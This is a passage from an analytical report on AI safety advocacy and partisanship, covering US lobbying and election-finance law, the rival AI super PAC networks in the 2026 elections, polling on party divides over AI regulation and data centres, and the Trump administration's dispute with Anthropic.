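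Leicht reports that advocates accused of astroturfing reply that a vote counts no matter who persuaded the voter. He answers that politicians treat protesters as a sample of wider opinion. Both are right about part of the problem, and polls can help separate the two issues. If independent surveys show broad support for a rule, a senator doesn't have to wonder whether the people calling about it are typical. A group that hides its funding is harder to defend, and any movement that rich AI employees pay for should disclose this before someone else does.

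There is also some evidence that radicals can help moderates. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British group that wants an end to new oil and gas projects, blocked the motorway around London for several days. Researchers surveyed the same people before and after and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. The increase was small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news. Leicht knew the research on such effects but thought they wouldn't apply to AI safety, because they require people to see moderates and radicals as clearly separate. In AI safety, the two groups often share donors and friends.

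Leicht recommended narrow organisations that speak for a particular group, such as artists worried about copyright, instead of a movement. He praised Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Such groups avoid the problem of shifting demands, but not the problem of who funds them. If safety donors fund an artists' group because they want allies in the next fight over preemption, they are doing roughly what he warns against, and the artists may still oppose a deal that the donors like.

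Events in 2026 partly support each side. Candidates in both parties responded to public anger about AI, as movement-builders had hoped, but the anger was mainly about data centres, much as Leicht had feared. This happened without a large safety movement, so staying out of mass politics doesn't keep the public's attention on safety either. A safety group can explain its concerns to people who are already organising and accept that it won't control what they ask for.

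### Britain's cross-party list

ControlAI, the advocacy group that briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, takes an approach between these strategies. It asks politicians individually to sign a public statement saying that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By early 2026, 112 had signed. They came from several parties, and from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as Westminster, and included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister.

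If every supporter had come through a briefing, the campaign would have won over three in four of the lawmakers it briefed, a remarkable rate of success. But the 112 supporters make up less than a tenth of the two houses at Westminster. Many are members of the House of Lords, who don't face elections and can take bolder positions. Signing also carries little political risk compared with voting against one's own party.

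The list has not produced a law. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. It then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, enough to pass a bill without any Conservative votes. At the end of 2025 it still hadn't introduced one, and British newspapers had reported that ministers were holding back partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the Lords, got his own AI bill through that house in 2024, but it lapsed when the general election was called.

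Cross-party support therefore serves a different purpose in Britain. A government with a majority doesn't need the opposition's votes, so the list mainly helps to embarrass ministers into keeping a promise and gives some assurance that the next government wouldn't repeal the resulting law. It may also make ministers less afraid that the opposition will attack them for acting. In Washington, where neither party can pass most laws alone, a planner needs votes more than signatures. The two dozen members of the new House caucus could matter more than the whole British list if they vote together on a bill, and four Republican senators would matter more still.

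## Lobbying, endorsements and election money

ControlAI and the British politicians who signed its statement risked little. American groups took much bigger risks in 2026, when two rival networks, one of them close to the AI safety movement, spent more than $100 million trying to influence who would write US AI laws.

### How far each action commits an organisation

An organisation that wants a safety law can do anything from publishing a study to paying for a candidate's advertisements. The more political its actions are, the harder they are to reverse. American law treats these actions differently depending on whether a charity or an advocacy group takes them.

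| Action | What the organisation commits itself to | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish research | Its findings | Allowed | Allowed |
| Answer officials' questions | Its findings and its advice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lobby for a bill | A particular text | Allowed up to a spending limit | Allowed |
| Advertise on an issue | A public position | Allowed, with a lower limit if the advertisement urges people to press legislators about a bill | Allowed |
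| Endorse a candidate | A person, with all that person's other views | Forbidden | Allowed if elections aren't its main activity |
| Pay for a campaign | That person's victory | Forbidden | Allowed if elections aren't its main activity |

Political commitments are harder to take back than research errors, which can be corrected in print. A group that lobbies for a bill has to defend the whole text, including the parts its allies insisted on. An endorsement ties the group to someone who may be excellent on audits but anger people on every other issue. *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden made many Trump supporters lose trust in it, although the journal gave his campaign no money. Campaign money is the hardest commitment to undo, because the group may soon need the vote of the candidate it tried to defeat.

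The order isn't exact, since a harsh issue advertisement can make more enemies than a quiet endorsement. Leicht reports that one of the advertisements Americans for Responsible Innovation ran against Lori Trahan's draft bill ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisement asked viewers to oppose preemption, not to vote against Trahan, but few would have distinguished between the two.

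### What American and British law allow

Both types of organisation are named after sections of the American tax code. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and in return the charity has to stay out of elections. According to *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, published by the federal tax authority (the IRS), a charity that supports or opposes a candidate, even indirectly, can lose its tax exemption. It may hold a forum where all the candidates discuss AI. But a voter guide that steered readers towards candidates who favour audits would probably break the rule even if it were non-partisan and those candidates came from both parties, because the ban also covers favouring a group of candidates.

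Charities may lobby as long as it isn't a substantial part of their work, a vague standard that makes many of them nervous. Most can choose a fixed spending limit under section 501(h) instead, by filing a form. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale. A charity that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its mission may spend $225,000 on lobbying, plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million. For a charity that spends $3 million, the limit is

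$225,000 + 0.05 × ($3,000,000 − $1,500,000) = $300,000,

or a tenth of its budget. Under GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*, at most a quarter of that, $75,000, may go on grassroots lobbying, which means asking the public to press legislators about a bill.

A charity that exceeds a limit pays a tax of 25% on the excess. If its limits were $300,000 for all lobbying and $75,000 for grassroots lobbying, a charity that spent $340,000 on lobbying would owe $10,000. It would owe the same if it spent $200,000 on lobbying, including $115,000 on grassroots work, because the tax applies to whichever excess is larger. A charity that lobbies too much over four years can lose its exemption, and the IRS won't then accept it as a 501(c)(4) group. The overall limit stops rising at $1 million, so a charity with a budget of $100 million can spend only 1% of it on lobbying.

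These limits are less of a burden than they look, because much of a planner's work doesn't count as lobbying. The official regulations, in the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, give examples. A charity isn't lobbying when it gives a legislator a paper on a problem, if the paper takes no view on a specific bill, or when it writes to an agency about how to apply an existing law. Technical advice doesn't count if a legislative committee requests it in writing, but volunteered testimony on a bill does. An article that praises a bill becomes grassroots lobbying only when it encourages readers to act, for example by calling their senator.

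A later campaign can make earlier spending on research count as lobbying, though. In one example, an organisation sends 50 people a report that takes sides on a bill. Two months later it mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators. The money it spent on the report in the six months before that mailing then counts as grassroots lobbying.

A 501(c)(4) advocacy group has much more freedom. The IRS lets it make lobbying its main activity. It may also support candidates as long as that isn't its main activity, though it may owe tax on that spending. Its donors generally can't deduct their gifts, but the public often doesn't learn their names.

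According to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, a super PAC may take money from individuals, companies and unions. It may not take money from foreigners or federal contractors, which could exclude an AI company that sells models to the government. The commission's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* sets out the ban on coordination between super PACs and candidates, so a candidate who dislikes a friendly super PAC's message may have no way to change it.

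Super PACs must report their donors, but the original source of the money can remain hidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. If an advocacy group gives to a super PAC, for instance, the super PAC's filing may name only the group. A donor can also legally fund a charity, an advocacy group and a super PAC with similar names and purposes. Few outsiders will remember which is which, so a charity that wants a reputation for neutrality shouldn't share a brand with a super PAC.

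In England and Wales, the rule depends on a charity's purpose rather than a spending limit. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* says a charity may campaign to change the law if this supports its charitable purpose, but changing the law can't be the reason it exists. The commission would refuse to register a group that existed to oppose an airport runway, but would accept an environmental charity that opposed the runway as part of wider work. By the same reasoning, a group that existed only to get superintelligence banned probably couldn't be a charity, while one that studied AI risks and also argued for a ban could. The Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities* adds that a charity may support a policy that a party also supports, but should seek to engage equally with all the major parties. It must never promote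 a party or candidate, or give a candidate money.

### Two networks, each with an arm in both parties

The AI industry's supporters organised first, launching Leading the Future in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used in the 2024 elections. The newsletter HR NEWS (2026), drawing on an analysis by The Intercept, describes the model as raising a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies in both parties. Public First was formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future.

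| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide | Chris Stewart and Brad Carson, former Republican and Democratic members of Congress |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Non-profit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
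| Stated aims | One national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws | Transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on chips, no preemption of state laws |

Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main super PAC reported only $50.3 million to the election authorities, according to NOTUS. Nearly all of that came in four gifts of $12.5 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the difference may be money for the non-profit arm, which doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks such spending.

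Sources disagree about how much of Public First's money came from Anthropic. HR NEWS cites reports of a $20 million gift in February, while Scripps News says that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from the company. Anthropic may have given more than once. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own.

Neither network's aims belong to one party, but voters had little chance to judge them. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs in Texas had vague names and ran advertisements that didn't mention AI. Two of the vaguely named PACs it cites, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, belong to Public First. Advertisements about popular subjects probably win more votes, but a safety group that campaigns this way can't then claim that voters chose its policy, and it looks evasive when a reporter traces the money.

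### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The two networks spent the most on the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the seat was so safe for his party that the primary would in practice choose his successor. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) notes that the district has the highest income per person in the country. Alex Bores, a member of the state Assembly who had sponsored New York's safety law for large AI developers, the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025. Leading the Future made him its first target. An early advertisement claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

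Estimates of the AI money spent for and against Bores differ mainly in the amount spent for him. HR NEWS reports that Public First's network spent about $13.2 million supporting him and Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million opposing him. Bloomberg's report on the elections, which NDTV Profit republished, gives $15 million for him and $8 million against him. Fortune (2026) also gives $8 million against him but $19 million for him, apparently because it includes other safety-minded super PACs. In all three counts, more AI money supported Bores than opposed him, although Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Big Tech's money "buried" him.

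Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg 11%. Fortune reports that in his victory speech Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken a strong interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future could claim that its money had beaten Bores. He had become known nationally for regulating AI, the industry had promised to stop him, and he lost by only four points. If about one voter in fifty had switched from Lasher to him, they would have tied, and $8 million of hostile advertising could plausibly have turned that many voters against him.

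According to The Intercept's analysis, many observers said nearly the opposite, that the attacks helped Bores by letting an assemblyman with little national fame run against some of the most powerful people in technology. Bores said that his opponents' spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. If so, he might have lost by more without the attacks.

The most likely explanation seems to be that Lasher won because he was already the favourite. He had endorsements from Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor and owner of the news agency, and a super PAC that Bloomberg supported spent $10 million on him. Leicht considers Lasher to have been the presumptive nominee from the start and thinks nobody has convincingly explained what all the AI money achieved. But the margin was small enough that any of the three sums could have decided the race, and there is no way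 to test whether one did.

Leading the Future lost some of its own support because of its attack on Bores. According to the Bloomberg report, Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. The safety groups, meanwhile, had spent heavily to elect a rival of the man who became the Democratic nominee. A Democratic nominee in that district is almost certain to enter Congress, so they may now need his vote.

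### What the November results can and can't show

After that primary, both networks mostly avoided close races. The Intercept counted $50.7 million spent on the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had added $7.4 million for the general election and Public First $1.1 million. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

These sums come to about $59 million. Bloomberg's totals are twice as high, at more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Bloomberg took Public First's figure from the group itself, and the figure may include advertising that the group doesn't have to report as election spending. Some of the spending also came after The Intercept's count ended. Comparing the two networks using one figure from each source could therefore be misleading.

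Bloomberg reported that voters elected ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed (59%). Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races (85%), with two still undecided. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

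The higher success rate doesn't mean that Leading the Future had more influence, because a group can achieve a high rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose, using invented chances, that 38 of its 48 candidates were certain to win and the other ten each had a 30% chance without its help. The expected number of winners would be 38 + 10 × 0.3 = 41, even if the money made no difference. If each of Public First's 17 candidates had a 35% chance without help, about six would have won on their own. Its ten victories would then suggest that it added about four members to Congress, despite its lower success rate.

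Leading the Future backed many likely winners. Fox News reported in the spring that the group was supporting Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, all endorsed by President Trump, and described two of them as frontrunners. The group also supported Jay Obernolte, the Republican who would soon introduce the main federal safety bill with Trahan. But the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, says that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost.

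Winners don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida. He then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". A better measure of influence would be whether, in the new Congress, the members it supported vote differently on AI from similar members it ignored.

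Even that comparison would miss the politicians who say nothing because they fear ending up like Bores. Leicht wrote last summer that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take positions on AI at all. He didn't name any of them, so it is hard to know how common this was. By November, dozens of Democrats had won on anti-tech platforms, which suggests that fear of the money didn't stop candidates from talking about AI altogether. It might still have stopped them from talking about catastrophic risk, because they could attack data centres without taking a position on it.

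The industry also has an easier task, because 41 senators can block a safety law with a filibuster. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made a similar point after the elections, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Access to a few dozen cautious legislators may be enough to block or weaken a bill. A safety network that spends the same amount with equal skill can therefore expect to achieve less.

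### Does paying both parties keep a cause non-partisan?

Paying for primaries in both parties is in one respect less partisan than it sounds, because most of the spending didn't affect which party governs. Both networks have backed winners in each party. When a group helps one Democrat defeat another in a safe seat, it changes what Democrats in Congress think about AI but not how many there are. The Bores primary was bitter, but it was never likely to cost his party a seat.

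In South Carolina, by contrast, Republicans were in danger of losing a Senate seat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Miller and colleagues report that American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC close to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in the final weeks of her campaign. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Leading the Future had also supported a Democrat, Jared Moskowitz of Florida, but with only about $300,000. Democrats who want to know whether the network is on their side will remember the spending for Graham, even though Leading the Future could say that it would have done the same for a friendly Democrat.

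They will also look at the donors' other gifts. Miller and colleagues count $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz over the election cycle and $50 million from the Brockmans, both mainly to Republicans. A Democratic super PAC doesn't offset those gifts, and Conway's departure made the network look even more one-sided.

Public First may end up leaning the other way, toward Democrats, without meaning to. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, reports that several Republicans it backed lost, while its Democrats did better. Democrats did very well in 2026, so this probably reflects the national mood more than anything Public First did. Still, the new members who owe it something will mostly be Democrats, and Republicans may notice that before they notice how the group divided its money.

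A third group, Guardrails Alliance, shows how easily party politics can enter this work. It started in June to oppose Leading the Future and other industry groups. It spent heavily against a Republican in Montana but also against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, so its spending didn't simply follow party lines. Yet after the elections its founder, Shaunna Thomas, said that siding with the industry had been a catastrophe and was "what the Trump administration and Republicans did". A Republican senator considering an audit bill could fairly take that as a sign that the group would campaign against him in 2028 even if he supported it.

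An organisation with an arm in each party should judge each payment by its purpose. If the payment would still have made sense if the candidates had swapped parties, it was probably about AI. The organisation has taken a side if its main reason for paying was to protect a party's majority or benefit from one.

### When money brings out more money

Leading the Future's fund led to Public First, and its fundraising success gave Guardrails Alliance a reason to exist. In the Bores race, the safety side spent between $1.60 and $2.40 for every dollar the industry spent against him, and still lost. Leicht thinks this will keep happening as long as a few well-known organisations hold most of the safety money. Each network wants to prove that it can win, so when one supports a candidate, the other has a reason to attack. Instead of matching its rival's spending, it can make the money itself the scandal,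 which costs much less.

He expects the problem to grow, because many employees of the leading developers will soon become rich when their companies go public. That is another reason he wants many separate safety groups. He also thinks a donation helps most early on, when it pays for testing messages and showing a politician that they can survive taking a safety position. After that, more money mostly makes advertising more expensive.

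There is a good case for replying to an attack, though. If Public First had not defended Bores, other legislators would have learned that writing a safety law brings $8 million of attacks and no help. Leicht admits that campaign operatives make this argument, and that it may have been worth something to stop Leading the Future from becoming as feared as Fairshake. Wiener and Rutinel then won with Public First's help, so writing an AI law evidently doesn't end a legislator's career.

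Voters may have done more than either network to reduce lawmakers' fear of industry money. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be more afraid of being on the wrong side of voters than of the industry's spending. If he is right, safety groups can save some of the money they would have spent matching their opponents in every race. They could keep enough to defend a sponsor who comes under attack, and otherwise avoid publicly calling a race a test of strength.

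### Money from a developer

Public First supports rules that Anthropic, its largest known donor, has to obey, which is better than the reverse. But those rules also apply to Anthropic's competitors, and critics already suspect the company of using regulation to raise its rivals' costs. Its financial interest was especially obvious in 2026, when it was preparing for what HR NEWS calls the largest stock-market debut in history.

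According to The Intercept, Anthropic gave money to Public First on the condition that it wouldn't be spent on elections. The condition has some value, but it doesn't fully separate Anthropic from the campaigns. Suppose Public First plans to spend $20 million on public education and $20 million on candidates, and its other donors will pay for either. If Anthropic pays for the education, the other donors' money can all go to candidates. The condition makes a difference only if the other donors would have refused to pay for campaigns, or if Public First wouldn't have done the educational work without Anthropic.

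Many voters will see a gift from a company's leader as a gift from the company. OpenAI isn't among the main donors to Leading the Future that NOTUS names, and it supported the Illinois safety law. Lasher still spoke of "two big AI companies", because OpenAI's president, Brockman, had helped fund the attack on Lasher's rival. This association with the company explains why OpenAI's employees were so angry with Brockman, and it is a warning to any Anthropic employee who plans to give a large sum privately.

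A defender of Public First can argue that it had few other potential funders, because not many people outside the industry both care about catastrophic risk and have tens of millions of dollars to spend. Without Anthropic's money, Leading the Future might have faced hardly any organised opposition in the spring. That is a reasonable defence for a campaign group, which can take a developer's money and remain neutral between the parties, provided it states where the money comes from and doesn't claim to be independent of the industry.

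A group that publishes research or advises officials has more credibility to lose. It may have to tell a senator whether Anthropic's safeguards work, or whether a rule Anthropic supports is a good one. If Anthropic pays a large part of the group's budget, the senator has little reason to trust the answer, even if it is true. Such a group can refuse developers' money, limit its political work to lobbying, and leave elections to organisations with different names, donors and staff.

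## Checking whether neutrality is holding, and what to do if it fails

A group can turn down AI developers' money and find sponsors in both parties, and its cause may still become associated with one party. The group needs to notice this while it can still respond. A planner can track how each party's legislators vote on safety bills, how far apart the parties' voters are on AI safety, how much those voters care about it, which party they trust on AI, and what opponents call the people who promote safety.

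### Sponsors and votes

Congressional votes probably give the earliest warning, because the parties in Congress divided on race about four years before their voters did. A simple measure is the share of Democrats who vote for a bill minus the share of Republicans who do. For the assault-weapons bans in the House, that gap grew from 48 points in 1994 to 97 in 2022.

For the Illinois audit law, the gap between the parties was zero in the state House, where nobody voted against the bill. In the state Senate, five of the 19 Republicans voted no and two of the 59 senators didn't vote, so the gap was between 26 and 29 points, depending on which party the two absent senators belonged to. This difference between two votes on the same law shows that a planner can learn little from a single vote in a small chamber.

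Vote counts also leave out bills that never reach a vote. Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah looked safe after its only recorded vote, but the White House then stopped it. Sponsor counts also need care, because counting projects instead of people would count Nathaniel Moran twice.

### How far apart the voters are

Whether the parties' voters appear to agree depends on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found almost no difference in general concern, while Mahoning Matters (2025) gives Pew's party figures on trust in the United States to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, covers support for more rules. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* reports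 an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026) and The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) each provide a survey on data centres.

| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
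| Trust the US to regulate AI (Mahoning Matters) | March 2025 | 36% | 54% | −18 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast (Daily Sabah) | October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Oppose a local data centre (The Conversation) | August 2026 | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| Oppose a local data centre (Boudreau) | September 2026 | 63% | 53% | 10 |

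Pew's headline added that "views on regulation differ", which is easy to misread. Pew had asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and someone who says no may want much stricter rules. The answers probably reflect who was in power. While Donald Trump was president, Republicans trusted the United States more than Democrats did. The pattern reversed for the European Union, with 54% of Democrats trusting it to regulate AI and 52% of Republicans not trusting it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) reported a similar shift in views of the federal government's ability to regulate AI. A planner should leave the trust question out of any measure of support for a safety law.

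The Navigator question is better. Majorities in both parties want more regulation, and independents, at 56%, are less likely to want it than members of either party, so support doesn't simply rise or fall from left to right. The 13-point gap is noticeable but much smaller than the gaps on guns or the climate.

The 25-point gap on speed is the most worrying figure in the table. Trump spent September arguing against a slowdown, and Republican voters may have taken their cue from him. But we can't conclude that the gap grew from 1 point to 25, because the two figures come from different questions. Similarly, the gap in September's data-centre survey was 14 points smaller than in August's, probably because the two pollsters worded the question differently or reached different people.

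Even with a single pollster, it takes at least three readings of the same question to tell a trend from a temporary fluctuation. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that Republicans went from 47% favourable and 48% unfavourable towards AI in September to 54% and 39% in October, just after Trump's summit with technology companies. The figures in December 2025 were 55% and 38%, so the change may reflect an unusual September rather than a party cue.

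Evidence from outside the United States is mixed. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in seven countries on how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted the answer. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk, knew more about it, or were older, richer or better educated. If risk perception drives support, a frightening accident should raise support across the political spectrum.

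But that result combines all seven countries, and Americans made up only about a seventh of the sample, so an American divide could disappear in the average. The result also concerns ideology, which isn't the same as party. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany that recorded which party they intended to vote for. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. People with left-wing and right-wing values may want much the same from AI policy until their parties tell them otherwise. That would reconcile the two studies, but neither tested it.

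### Data centres, AI in general and catastrophe

A planner can learn little from people's views on data centres about whether they support rules to prevent catastrophe. When the researchers writing in The Conversation asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. In Boudreau's survey, the leading worries were energy use and higher bills (44%) and scarce water (38%). A developer could address these environmental and local concerns by building in a desert, generating its own power and recycling its water, without making its AI any less dangerous.

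General unease about AI is closer to the subject but still vague. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Their concern might be about fake videos, their children's homework or their jobs.

In the AP-NORC poll, which has the best recent question on catastrophic risk, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, including most Democrats and most Republicans, Daily Sabah reports. The parties differed more over goals that compete with human control. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. So Republicans may well agree that AI should stay under human control and still reject a rule if they are told it helps China.

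Human control is also easy to favour, since hardly anyone will tell an interviewer that machines should operate without it. A planner should therefore ask about the actual proposal and include its main drawback. For example, a poll could ask whether a company should have to wait 45 days to release a model that fails a safety audit, even if a Chinese company might release one first. Asking that question in the same words every six months and tracking the gap between the parties would be more useful than all the figures above.

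### How much voters care, and whom they trust

Measures of salience depend even more on the question asked. In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). That makes 56%, although some accounts say the question covered both AI and data centres. But voters could name as many factors as they liked. CBS News (2026) reports that roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living.

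AI ranks far lower when people have to choose among priorities. About 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with 8 in 10 for lowering the cost of living, according to KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026). In Boudreau's September survey, only 16% named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) shows that the exit poll's question on the country's most important problem didn't include AI among its six options.

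The rise from 7% to 16% is worth watching because it gives party strategists a reason to claim the issue, though they haven't yet managed to. Navigator Research found that 32% trusted Democrats more on AI, 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans more, and 44% trusted neither or weren't sure, compared with only 20% on immigration.

A New York Times/Siena poll in September had Republicans ahead on AI by 42% to 40%, well within the margin of error. AI was the only issue on which they led (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In that poll, 18% chose neither party, less than half of Navigator's figure, which suggests that many people pick a side only when an interviewer nudges them. Polls differ on which party is ahead, which is good news for a non-partisan campaign. The campaign should start to worry if the share choosing neither party falls towards the level on immigration,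 whichever party gains.

### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

After the elections, some commentators treated the exit poll as proof that voters had punished Republicans over AI. The 56% who called data centres a crucial or major factor reportedly chose Democrats by 65% to 33%. Nationally, Democrats won the House vote by about 56% to 42%, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). From these figures one can work out how the other 44% voted:

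Democrats: (56 − 0.56 × 65) ÷ 0.44 = 19.6 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 45%

Republicans: (42 − 0.56 × 33) ÷ 0.44 ≈ 23.5 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 53%

Democrats won by 32 points among voters who said data centres mattered a lot and lost by about 9 among the rest, which looks like a very large effect.

But the same figures could appear even if data centres hadn't changed a single vote. Suppose that, out of 100 voters, 56 chose Democrats and 42 chose Republicans for reasons unrelated to data centres. An interviewer then asks each of them whether data centres were a major factor. If 65% of the Democrats' voters and 44% of the Republicans' voters say yes, that is about 36 and 18 people respectively. Together with one supporter of a minor party, they make up the 56% who called data centres a major factor, and 65% of that group voted for Democrats and 33% for Republicans.

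Democratic voters had reasons to say yes more often. CBS News found that they were angrier about the state of the country and more likely to call the cost of living crucial. Trump had also championed data centres, so disliking them was another complaint against him. In the exit poll, three quarters of voters thought the economy was doing badly, and that group split 70 to 28 for Democrats, a similar pattern.

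Many Republicans disliked data centres but voted Republican anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new one in their area. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres but still lost, perhaps because voters doubted that he had really changed his mind, or because they were voting on other issues.

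The survey in The Conversation is better evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But they interviewed 1,000 people only once, in August, after Democratic candidates had been attacking data centres for months. Some respondents may have picked a candidate first and then adopted that candidate's view of data centres. To tell which came first, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after the issue became prominent, and see whether those who turned against data centres then changed parties.

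Local and state ballot measures are more informative for a planner, because voters judged the policy without a party label beside it. They approved 40 of 41 measures to limit data centres, including some in Kansas, Ohio and North Dakota, which all voted for Trump in 2024. Many people must have voted to limit data centres and for a Republican on the same day.

### The Trump administration and Anthropic

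Counting opponents' labels is the crudest measure. Each month, a planner can count how many of party leaders' statements describe safety rules as the other party's project, much as Merkley and Stecula counted party cues in climate news. In September, Rothschild reports, Trump raged online about "doomers", an insult that doesn't assign anyone to a party. He had been more specific about Anthropic in February.

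The quarrel began in October 2025, when Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied that the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the spread of state AI laws. He later accused it of presenting itself as an opponent of the administration. He could point to several facts. Anthropic had hired several former Biden officials, opposed the moratorium on state laws and endorsed California's SB 53, and Dario Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president in 2024.

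Amodei answered in a statement that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics". He listed where his company and the administration agreed, and mentioned the company's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million.

That contract caused the next fight, because the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, while the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case went on, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism.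 In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation.

A party does not seem able to make a cause partisan simply by saying so. The president himself had applied the label and backed it with the government's purchasing power, yet in October 61% of Republicans still wanted more regulation of AI. Republicans in Congress had sponsored safety bills that summer, and Trump had signed his White House accord with Anthropic and five other companies in September.

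One reason may be that most people weren't paying attention. Navigator Research found that 83% of Americans didn't know who Amodei was. The February dispute also concerned surveillance and weapons, which have little to do with whether a developer should hire an auditor. And Democratic leaders didn't adopt the company's safety agenda as their own. Some Democrats defended Anthropic, but so did Republican critics of the Pentagon's conduct, such as Senator Thom Tillis. A party can probably make a company partisan by itself, but to make a cause partisan it needs opponents who accept the label, or years of repetition that voters notice.

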